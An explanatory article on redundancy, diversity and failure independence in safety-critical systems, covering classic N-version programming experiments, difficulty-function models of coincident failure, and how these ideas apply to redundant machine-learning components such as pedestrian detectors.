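# Redundancy and diversity in safety architectures that use machine learning

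## What redundancy, diversity and independence mean in safety engineering

Redundancy and diversity are two ways of keeping a critical function working when part of a system fails. Redundancy means giving the system more ways to perform the function than it needs, such as a second braking circuit, a third flight computer or a spare pump. Diversity means making the duplicates different from one another, so that whatever disables one is less likely to disable the rest. Nuclear plants, aircraft and railways have long used both, and the theory behind them was developed for machinery and, later, hand-written software. Developers now use machine learning in the same kinds of system, for instance to detect pedestrians from a car's camera, and they duplicate the learned parts too.

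Engineers duplicate components because a single one is often not reliable enough, and because even a reliable one is hard to prove reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the software-based shutdown system for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. (The regulator later accepted one in 1,000.) Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive a rule in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* for how much testing such a target requires. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a tester needs about three divided by the target failure rate in consecutive trials without a failure. A target of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials, and one in 100 million takes about 300 million. Two units that each meet the one-in-10,000 target would together meet the one-in-100-million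 target, provided that they fail independently.

### The terms

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* explains redundancy, diversity and independence with the example of a person who must not oversleep. Several clock radios provide redundancy, but one power cut silences them all. A wind-up clock, a battery-powered phone and a call from a friend add diversity, so a power cut no longer stops every alarm. These physically different alarms can still all fail through the same kind of mistake about the time. In the example, the sleeper accidentally sets every alarm for seven in the evening, and the friend, who lives in another time zone, calls at seven her time. The remedy is to have other family members set some of the alarms.

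A *channel* is one complete path from input to decision that can perform the safety function alone. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky's *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* describes nuclear protection systems in which each channel reads the plant data itself and can start a safe shutdown alone. *Redundancy* is having more channels than the function needs, whether identical or not. *Diversity* is the differences between redundant channels that are meant to stop them failing together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives different working principles, design teams and manufacturers as examples. A reactor that trips on a pressure limit and also on a temperature limit has diversity of function.

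A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several channels from a single cause, such as a design defect, a maintenance error or an earthquake. The IAEA calls it a *common-mode failure* if the channels also fail in the same way, but many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

*Independence* here means statistical independence, in which the failure of one channel does not change the probability that another fails. Engineers often use the word for separation, such as different rooms, different power supplies, or teams that do not talk to each other. A designer can separate channels, but they may still not be statistically independent. The IAEA includes the word "independent" in its definition of diversity, so a reader could mistake independence for a design feature rather than a desired result. Such loose usage predates machine learning. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety Classification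 for I&C Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* lists redundancy and diversity among the concepts that regulators often define vaguely or inconsistently.

### Broken parts and wrong designs

Hardware can fail because of wear, overheating or stray radiation. Such faults mostly affect one unit at a time, so an identical spare is a good defence. A design fault, by contrast, is present in every copy from the day of manufacture. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if a program fails once on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. An identical copy that receives the same input will therefore fail at the same moment.

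*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes cases in which redundant computers failed together. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference units, which track position and motion, with the same hardware and software. When a number grew too large for its storage, the active unit shut down as designed, but the backup could not take over because it had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket was lost. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without another observed failure of this type.

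A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Suppose the same trained network runs on two chips that receive the same camera image, and a comparator checks that their answers match. If one chip breaks, or radiation flips a bit in its memory, the answers differ and the comparator raises an alarm. But if the network mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, both chips carry out the same arithmetic and give the same wrong answer, so the comparator can't detect errors that come from the network itself.

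In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) presented one image 10,000 times to a network trained to read handwritten digits and got the same output values every time. They therefore skipped the experiment with two identical networks, which could have revealed only random hardware errors. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends running identical AI components and accepting a result only when they agree. It lists the two AI chips in Tesla's driving computer as a known use. The advice is sound for broken or tampered hardware. CSIRO also recommends the pattern as protection against a component that makes bad decisions, but it fails in that case because the identical copies will agree on the bad decision.

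Giving each copy its own input helps somewhat. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misread and rotated them one degree at a time. The network recognised each image at some angle. Ashmore and colleagues call this approach data diversity and think its benefit is limited, because two working sensors on the same aircraft give nearly the same readings.

Design faults are still unpredictable. Littlewood and colleagues consider all the demands a system could meet, including a subset on which the program gives the wrong response. Nobody knows which demand will come next, so nobody knows when the program will fail. The probability of failure is the total probability of the demands in that subset. The same model applies to a neural network, where the subset is the images it gets wrong.

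### How much a second channel buys

Suppose two channels each fail on a randomly chosen input with probability p. Let X₁ equal 1 when channel 1 fails and 0 when it works, and define X₂ likewise for channel 2. Both channels fail exactly when X₁X₂ = 1, so the probability of a *joint failure* is the average value of X₁X₂. Under independence that average is p × p = p². The *failure correlation* ρ (rho) measures how far the truth departs from this. It is the covariance of X₁ and X₂, which is P(both fail) − p², divided by the variance of either one, which is p(1−p):

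ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1−p))

Solving for the joint failure gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

The first term is the probability that both channels would fail together if they were independent, and the second is the probability added by correlation between their failures. For p = 10⁻⁴, the Sizewell figure, independent channels fail together once in 100 million demands. With ρ = 0.01, the second term is almost exactly 10⁻⁶ and the total is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times the probability for independent channels.

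| Failure correlation ρ | Both channels fail (p = 10⁻⁴) | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000-fold |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 1 million | 99-fold |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 20,000 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | none |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between the failures of two channels greatly reduces the benefit of redundancy, because it is large compared with p, the probability that each channel fails. If the first channel has failed, the second fails with probability p + ρ(1−p), which is the joint failure probability divided by p. With p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.01, this is about one in 100, compared with one in 10,000 if the failures were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the full benefit requires ρ to be of the same order as p, and remark that correlations even as low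 as 0.01 "are rarely found in nature". More reliable components make this condition stricter. At p = 10⁻⁶, a ρ of 0.01 still gives only a hundredfold improvement, compared with a millionfold under independence.

The value of ρ also depends on the inputs. Two pedestrian detectors that rarely fail together in sunshine may often do so in fog, so a ρ measured in sunshine is not a reliable estimate for fog.

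Security engineers use the same multiplication when they layer defences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues for layers of protection around a generative model because an attack must get past every one, so the layers' miss rates multiply if they fail independently. Four independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would let through one in 10,000, but if all four missed the same attacks, they would let through one in ten.

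### Ways of arranging the channels

Where a safe action exists, such as stopping a reactor, the simplest arrangement lets either channel trigger it. Salako and Strigini (2013) define a one-out-of-N system like this as one that works if at least one channel works. With two channels, the formula above gives the probability of missing a real emergency. This arrangement produces more false alarms than a single channel would, because a false alarm from either channel triggers the action. A reactor operator may tolerate them, but a car that brakes hard for pedestrians who are not there is a hazard.

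Majority voting requires two of three channels to agree, so one channel can neither cause a false alarm alone nor block the action. If the channels fail independently, each with probability p = 10⁻⁴, the vote would fail about three times in 100 million, because any of three pairs could fail together. Two failed channels outvote the correct one if they give the same wrong answer, but if their answers differ, the voter has no majority and the system can fall back to a safe response. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, note that studies of character-recognition networks drew this distinction in the late 1990s. With only two channels, a voter can detect a disagreement but cannot resolve it. Doran and Reif compared two differently built networks that each read about 99.5% of digits correctly, and the two disagreed on 0.46% of the images. A real system would need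 a safe response to each of these disagreements.

In a third arrangement, a primary channel acts while a checker monitors it. Ashmore and colleagues report that each flight control computer on the Airbus A320 has a control channel and a monitoring channel with different software, and that the system cuts the computer off if the two outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. The checker can be less capable than the primary. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental self-driving golf cart that measured distances with a laser scanner and used a stereo camera as the check. The arrangement becomes dangerous when the primary errs and the checker misses the error. If those two events have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of both is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)), the earlier formula for channels with unequal probabilities. A separate component that can block or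 replace the primary channel's action is called a *guard*.

The last arrangement keeps a backup that takes over once the system detects that the primary has failed. It needs working detection and a backup that the same cause has not already disabled. NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, kept a second flight server ready, but it ran the same software as the first, so a latent fault shut down both and disrupted up to 1,900 flights. By contrast, the backup worked on an A320 flight where both computers of one type failed because the air conditioning had failed and a batch of parts could not withstand the heat. The aircraft's other flight computers, which used a different processor, took over. Identical hardware can therefore also fail together when the units share their surroundings and suppliers.

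### What learned components can have in common

Developers build a learned component from examples rather than by writing rules. They gather *training data*, such as 100,000 street photographs, and attach *labels*, the correct answers, such as an outline around each pedestrian. They also choose an *architecture*, the layout of the network's layers and connections. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers that start at random values. A *random seed* fixes those starting values and often the order of the examples. Training then adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs come close to the labels. Many developers start with a *base model* instead of random weights. This is a large network already trained on a broad mass of data, which they adapt to their task with far fewer examples.

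A trained network may misidentify one cyclist in a thousand even if its code contains no programming errors, so there is no faulty line to correct. Two copies of a language model may answer differently, because many language models choose their words partly at random. But both copies draw from the same probabilities, so a mistake that is likely from one is just as likely from the other.

Two learned components can share any of the following:

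- the definition of the task (if the instructions for "pedestrian" forget people in wheelchairs, both components inherit the omission)
- training data, either the same files or separate collections from the same roads and seasons, with the same situations missing from both
- labels, through the same annotators, the same instruction sheet or the same automatic labelling program
- architecture and training method, including the measure of error that training tries to reduce
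- the random seed
- the base model, with whatever weaknesses survive adaptation
- software tools and type of chip
- the sensor, and any processing of its signal before the network receives it
- the developers and the test set, so that an error which escapes testing in one escapes in the other

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend varying development tools, architectures and training data, and using testers who are separate from the developers. Their list does not include base models. In experiments on small image classifiers, Gottschalk and colleagues varied training data, architecture and starting weights in every combination. Such variation is cheap because a second network may need only a new seed and some computing time, whereas a second team of programmers costs about as much as the first. But the cheapest changes only make the networks' weights differ, while the benefit in the formula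 depends on how differently the networks fail.

Views differ on whether redundancy and diversity, as traditionally defined, still provide what a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate) needs when the channels come from similar data or a single base model. Some hold that the old definitions suffice, because engineers have known for decades that separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance, and learned components are another case of this. Others hold that diversity must be redefined for learned components. *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems* (Madahar and Ashmore, 2019) points out that diverse software has proved difficult and expensive to achieve, and that machine learning can lower the cost of producing it. Others look to the sensors, and expect channels that use camera, radar and laser signals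 to fail for different physical reasons. Still others would rely on a simpler, conventionally engineered guard that can overrule the learned channels, rather than on agreement among them.

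## The view that the existing meanings already cover learned components

On this view, redundancy, diversity and independence can keep their present meanings, because none of them depends on how developers make a channel. Two channels can fail on the same input whether people wrote them or a training algorithm produced them. Since the 1980s engineers have had a mathematical account of why separately written programs fail together, and they can extend it to networks trained on similar data. The argument draws mostly on works about hand-written software, but its conclusion that learned components need no new concepts goes beyond those works.

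Littlewood and colleagues already separate three things that engineers call diversity. *Process diversity* means that people build the versions in different ways, *product diversity* means that the finished versions differ, and *failure diversity* means that they fail on different inputs. Failure diversity is the goal, and the other two are means that may not achieve it. These terms also apply to learned components. Two networks trained from different random seeds, for example, have little process diversity, much product diversity, and a failure diversity that is unknown until somebody measures it.

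### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs from one specification, and the system votes on their outputs. Early analyses assumed that these programs would fail independently. Some proponents also expected to save on testing, since the vote would make up for weaker versions. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a suggestion that hobbyist programmers could supply versions by mail order. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately still make mistakes on the same parts of a problem. No earlier experiment had properly tested the assumption statistically.

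They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, an aerospace company's specification for a program that would read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they produced 27 programs, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

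Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 output values with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project. A program counted as failing on an input if any of the values differed or it crashed. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight failed at once, and joint failures were so frequent that the statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

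Redundancy still helped, since the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed at most 1.5 times in a million, less than a twentieth of its actual rate. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A safety case concerns one system, so an average gain across many possible systems is weak evidence about that system.

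### The dispute over the experiment

The most persistent critics of the Knight and Leveson experiment were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

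Avizienis held that Knight and Leveson's experiment had measured a casual classroom process. He argued that N-version programming needs strict rules for isolating the teams and communicating with them, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were better than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though the inputs may have been unusually hard. As for isolation, some of their own programmers lived 3,000 miles apart, and every correlated failure involved versions from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student with none.

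The critics also cited a later UCLA study in which six versions had 82 faults before acceptance, and only two of those faults were identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. In their own programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, had often caused failures on the same input. The UCLA papers gave no failure rates, so nobody could check whether those versions failed independently. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

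Joseph argued that versions that fail in different ways should not count against the method, because a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output when it needs one has failed. Both positions are reasonable, for different systems. A reactor can shut down when its channels disagree, but an aircraft about to land cannot. The distinction between matching and differing wrong answers disappears for some learned components. A detector that reports only whether a pedestrian is present has one possible wrong answer for any image, so two detectors that are wrong about the same image always agree.

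Knight and Leveson compared five experiments, but only their own and a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities tested independence. The NASA study ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. Knight and the critic Kelly both co-wrote its published report, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Knight and Leveson wrote that their own experiment had rejected independence for one problem and that they did not know whether the finding extended to others.

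### Why separately written programs fail together

Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, had by then shown why independence was unlikely in general. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a given development process could produce, each with some probability. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x.

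Draw one program, and let the next input X also be random. The probability p that the program fails is the average of θ(X) over the inputs. Now draw a second program separately. On any fixed input x, the two fail independently of each other, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(X)². The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, and therefore

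P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ(X))

The first term is what independence would give. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins that do not influence each other. Each comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

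The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a program from this process fails on each of them with probability 0.1, and that no program fails on the rest. Then p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and if failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 10⁻⁶. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. Adding the second channel therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of 10, instead of the factor of 1,000 expected under independence. The added term in the formula for joint failures was ρp(1−p), so the average failure correlation for this process is the variance of θ divided by p(1−p), or about 0.1.

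Careful separation of the teams cannot remove this term, because the derivation already assumes perfect separation. The term also applies however good the programs are. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low rate of coincident errors does not show independence, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. In their example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause at most a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote among five such programs fails about 100 times less often than one program, whereas independence predicts that it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

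Voting can even make failure more likely. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, the correct answer is likely to lose the vote, and adding versions makes this more likely still. Eckhardt and Lee thought such inputs unlikely in practice, but the same condition applies to an image that most networks of a given kind get wrong.

### Two development methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same process. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two different ones, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. On a fixed input x, a program from method A and a program from method B both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

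P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than independent methods would. In the example above, suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs. If the two sets are the same, the joint failure rate is 10⁻⁴ as before. If half the hard inputs are common to both, it is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If no input is hard for both, the methods never fail together. The joint failure rate matches that of independent methods when they share exactly 1% of their hard inputs, the overlap expected by chance.

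Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. Littlewood and Miller had calculated the covariance for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for a set from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, a case the later review calls "rather a contrived one". Using different methods can still bring a useful gain when the covariance is positive. If two methods are equally good but have difficulty with different things, one program from each will on average make a better pair than two programs from the same method.

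Mixing methods may not help if they are not "equally good". Littlewood and colleagues describe a second method that is very different from the first but much less reliable. Its programs may fail so often, even on inputs where programs from the first method fail only occasionally, that a mixed pair is worse than two programs from the first method. A developer who pairs an accurate network with a weaker one for the sake of diversity faces the same trade-off. The benefit of mixing also depends on how the channels are arranged. With majority voting among three channels, one can construct cases in which mixing methods makes the system less reliable.

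Designers can infer from all this what should improve reliability, but not by how much. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, which reports an experiment on a large population of programs, describes it as an open question how much deliberate differences between components improve reliability. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the certification of the Airbus A320 family did not rely on its diverse software. On the view that the existing meanings suffice, designers should likewise include diversity without relying on it for certification when nobody has measured its effect.

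### Measurements on thousands of programs

Twenty-seven student programs are a small sample of what a development process could produce. A public programming contest, the Online Judge, later provided much larger samples. Its website posts problems and automatically checks the programs that people around the world submit. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written for one specification and then 89,402 programs for 60 specifications.

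In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, the doctoral thesis behind this work, van der Meulen (2008) tested the programs for most problems on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs. Van der Meulen kept only each author's first submission and discarded programs that failed on every input. To see how the benefit of a second program depends on program quality, van der Meulen removed the least reliable programs step by step and recalculated the average gain each time.

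For reliable programs, a pair failed on average about 100 times less often than a single program. For unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. Van der Meulen concludes that faults become more correlated as programs improve, but a constant failure correlation would produce much the same pattern. With ρ = 0.01 and programs that fail one time in ten, a pair is 9.2 times better than one program, close to the tenfold gain under independence. With programs that fail one time in 10,000, the same ρ limits the gain to the factor of 99 calculated earlier. Under either explanation, near-independence among unreliable components, whether programs or networks, is no reason to expect it among reliable ones.

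The contest also made it possible to observe the difficulty function, which had been only a theoretical idea because no one had enough programs for one specification. For one exercise, 8,069 authors submitted a faulty first attempt, and among these attempts there were 1,012 different sets of failing inputs. Only a few of these sets were common, and a handful of bugs determined most of the function's shape. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen had begun this work with the same collection of programs in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*.

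Using different programming languages did little to reduce joint failures. Programmers who wrote in Pascal made almost no mistakes in a common kind of loop that C and C++ programmers got wrong in many ways, but pairs of programs written in two languages were only slightly better on average than pairs written in one.

The contest has obvious weaknesses as evidence about safety systems. Its programs are small, its participants chose themselves, and nobody controlled how they worked. What it adds is breadth, since the 60 specifications cover several kinds of problem, and the finding that pairs help by a large but limited factor held up across them. (The same question has come back now that language models can write versions cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.)

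### Carrying the theory over to training

Neither model refers to programmers, so the development process can be a training procedure with a fixed architecture and dataset and a new random seed for each run. The theory fits this case better than its original one in one respect, which is its assumption that two programs are separate random draws. Two training runs with separately drawn seeds satisfy that assumption almost exactly, while for human teams it is an idealisation because they may have read the same textbook.

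Sharing a dataset needs one more step, and Popov and Littlewood (2004) provide a template for it in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. They considered two versions that developers test on the same suite, removing every fault it reveals. Before testing, the versions fail independently on any fixed input. Afterwards they do not, because the reliability of both depends on the same suite. If the suite missed a certain type of fault, both versions may still contain it. The probability that both fail on an input is therefore higher than under independence by the variance, across possible suites, of the probability that a tested version fails on it. Knight and Leveson's separate acceptance tests avoided this effect.

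Popov and Littlewood do not discuss datasets, but they write that their formalism "seems applicable to modelling any kind of commonality". To apply it, let θ(x, d) be the probability that a network trained on dataset d fails on input x, and let θ(x) be its average over the datasets that the same collection procedure could have produced. Two networks trained on separately collected datasets both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Two networks trained on one dataset both fail with the average of θ(x, d)², which is θ(x)² plus the variance of θ(x, d) across datasets. Averaging over inputs gives

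P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ(X)) + the average over inputs of Var_d(θ(x, d))

The last term is the added risk from sharing the data. Adding detail to the earlier example shows its size. Suppose the hard 1% of inputs are cyclists at dusk, and one in ten of the possible datasets contains no such cyclists. Suppose also that a network trained on one of those datasets always fails on cyclists at dusk, and that other networks never do. A randomly chosen network still fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, so p is still 10⁻³.

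| Two networks that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Failures independent | 1 in 1 million |
| Separately collected datasets | 1 in 10,000 |
| One shared dataset | 1 in 1,000 |

If the networks share a training dataset, either both have seen cyclists at dusk or neither has, so the second adds nothing. Real cases will be less extreme, because networks trained on the same data do not all fail on the same inputs. The same formula covers a shared base model if d stands for the model from which developers adapt both networks.

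The formula also distinguishes between a gap in one dataset and a gap in the collection process. If a company never records in snow, all its datasets lack snow, so the variance across them is zero and a second dataset collected the same way would not help. The failures appear in the variance of θ instead, since snow is hard for every network that this process could produce. To reduce them, a developer needs a different collection process, the situation Littlewood and Miller described with two difficulty functions.

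Popov and Littlewood suggest further uses of their formalism that have close counterparts in machine learning. When project managers send the same clarification of the specification to every team, they in effect run a common test on all the versions. A wrong clarification instead makes every version fail on the inputs concerned. A mistake in the instructions for annotators does the same to every network trained on their labels. Salako has since generalised both of the older models to developments that depend on each other, so the theory extends beyond the ideal case of isolated teams.

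Sharing can still be the right choice. Popov and Littlewood consider a developer with two test suites who can run tests cheaply. Using both suites on both versions makes the versions more alike, but it also removes more faults from each, and the system as a whole improves. One could argue in the same way for training two networks on all the available data instead of giving each half. However, Popov and Littlewood assume that fixing a fault never creates a new one, whereas additional training can make a network fail on inputs that it used to get right. The formula for joint failures still applies, because it holds for any θ(x, d), but there is no longer a guarantee that sharing more data does no harm.

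### The advice of the TIGARS project

TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on how to show that self-driving vehicles are safe, explicitly applied the classical results to learned components. In the project's technical notes, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) return to data from Knight and Leveson and from van der Meulen and Revilla. They report that a diverse second version reduces the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average. They call the correlation between failures a robust result, repeated in experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others.

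Bloomfield and colleagues use the established terms in their recommendations without redefining them. They consider diversity a sound principle and recommend that system architects use it to reduce reliance on any single learned component. They say architects should not assume that failures are independent, and should base estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible. They also want those responsible for a vehicle to weigh diversity against the complexity it adds and the new openings it gives attackers.

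They also suggest dividing the operating conditions by type of difficulty, and tried this on a small radio-controlled car. One network classified each image as showing a straight or a corner, then passed it to a network trained for that situation, which chose the steering angle. In early offline tests the combination did significantly better than a single network, but the first network sometimes sent an image to the wrong steering network. Neither steering network can cover for the other, so they are not redundant channels in the usual sense, and a mistake by the first network affects the whole system.

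The TIGARS advice is good evidence that safety engineers can apply the old concepts to learned channels, but weaker evidence that those concepts are sufficient. The figure of one or two orders of magnitude comes from hand-written programs, and Bloomfield and colleagues give no corresponding figure for networks.

### Rare inputs and the difficulty function

A critic can accept the mathematics and still object that it is useless for a trained model, because nobody can observe the difficulty function where it matters. Calculating θ(x) requires both the input x and its correct answer, and the inputs that cause joint failures are often ones nobody thought to collect. Suppose one input in 100,000 is of a strange kind on which half of all networks fail, and networks are otherwise perfect. Each network then fails five times in a million, and a pair fails together 2.5 times in a million, so the second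 network only halves the risk. Independence would predict 2.5 joint failures in 100 billion. A test set of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no strange inputs, and the measured variance of θ(x) is then zero.

Defenders can answer that this was always so. Littlewood and colleagues write that the function is unlikely to be estimable in practice, and Popov and Littlewood leave open whether anyone can estimate the variances and covariances. Both works present the models as a way to understand dependence, not to calculate it for a given system. Learned components make the function easier to observe than it was for conventional software, at least on the available inputs. A software project would need many separately written programs, while a developer can train a hundred networks and count how many fail on each available image.

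Defenders also argue that an assessor does not need the difficulty function. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot derive a system's reliability from the reliability of its versions and must measure the system itself. Engineers completed such a test for the Sizewell B reactor, with about 46,000 representative demands and no failures, which gives 99% confidence in the target of no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. The test requires the same number of demands whether the system contains one channel or two, and whether or not those channels are learned.

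This reply preserves the definitions but makes them less useful to assessors. If assessors must test the whole system to the full target, they can no longer combine two modest test results into a stronger claim, which was part of the appeal of redundancy. Showing that the pair in the example fails on no more than 2.5 inputs in a million would take about 1.8 million representative inputs without a joint failure, each with a known correct answer.

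## The view that diversity must be defined anew for learned components

Supporters of a new definition accept the formulas for joint failure but dispute what counts as evidence of diversity. An engineer can claim diversity in a safety case by describing the development process, for instance that two teams built the channels in different programming languages with different tools. Such evidence was relevant for hand-written programs, though never sufficient, because the faults came from the people who wrote the code. It can be almost irrelevant for learned components, because different teams with different code may still produce models that fail on the same inputs.

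### Where the errors come from

Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, attributes the need for a new definition to the source of errors, which for a learned model is mainly the training data and the learning algorithm rather than faults in the code. Two companies might build pedestrian detectors without any contact but train them on the same public collection of street photographs. If nobody in those photographs uses crutches, both detectors might miss people who do, even though the safety case could truthfully list separate staff, offices and code.

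*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) raises the same worry about hospitals. If several of them develop dose-prediction models from similar public data, they could all prescribe wrong doses at once. Li and colleagues trained six models on one set of Californian house prices, using algorithms that ranged from linear regression to neural networks. Errors were positively correlated in every pair of models, and strongly so among three that used different algorithms. Some of that correlation would appear even between the best possible models, because when a house sells for an unusual price for reasons that are not in the data, every model is wrong in the same direction.

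### Process, ingredients and behaviour

Under a definition by *process*, two channels are diverse if different people, tools or methods produced them. Littlewood and colleagues call this process diversity, and N-version programming relied on it. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, cites theoretical work which found that different development decisions are very likely to produce different behaviour. Process evidence is also convenient, because contracts and tool lists exist before anyone has run either channel.

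A definition by *ingredients* is based on a model's data, architecture, random seed and training objective, and on the input it receives in operation. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, combine ingredients with process. They call for three or more components that differ in model, training data and development team, or that receive different kinds of input. They suggest that assessors could then treat unintended outputs from such components as a "safe fault", a category that the car safety standard ISO 26262 applies to three or more independent hardware faults. This works only if the components are independent, which a list of ingredients cannot establish.

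Under a definition by *behaviour*, diversity depends only on which inputs each model gets wrong. *DSpot* (2015), which concerns ordinary software, loosely defines one kind of diversity as "different outputs for the same input". The concept is not new, since Littlewood and colleagues' failure diversity is close to the behavioural definition. The view would change how safety cases use the word, because they could call models "diverse" only if somebody had measured the difference in their failures.

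Two networks can count as diverse under one definition but not under another. If two teams train the same architecture on the same dataset, the resulting networks have process diversity but hardly any diversity of ingredients. If one engineer trains one network on daytime photographs and a second on night-time photographs, the networks have diversity of ingredients but hardly any process diversity.

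### A pair of networks, counted input by input

Suppose networks A and B classify the same 1,000 test inputs. A fails on 50 and B on 40, including 20 inputs on which both fail. On 12 of those 20, they give the same wrong answer. A comparator accepts an answer if the networks agree and raises an alarm if they disagree.

| Result | Inputs | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 930 | accepts |
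| Only A wrong | 30 | alarm |
| Only B wrong | 20 | alarm |
| Both wrong, different answers | 8 | alarm |
| Both wrong, same answer | 12 | accepts |

Independence predicts 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 joint failures, a tenth of the actual number. The failure correlation is

ρ = (0.020 − 0.05 × 0.04) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.42

The comparator accepts 942 answers, of which 12 are wrong, and comparing outputs cannot identify those 12. In service, where nobody knows the correct answers, an operator would see 58 alarms per 1,000 inputs whether there were 12 identical errors or none. A low alarm rate is therefore not evidence that identical errors are rare.

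Learned classifiers have particular reasons to make identical errors. Doran and Reif point out that most of them have no "don't know" output, so they must give a best-effort answer. When two networks are given an object unlike anything in their training data, each must assign it a familiar label, and they may well assign the same one. With ten possible answers and every wrong one equally likely, about two of the 20 joint failures would match by chance. Twelve matches would suggest a common cause, such as a batch of mislabelled images.

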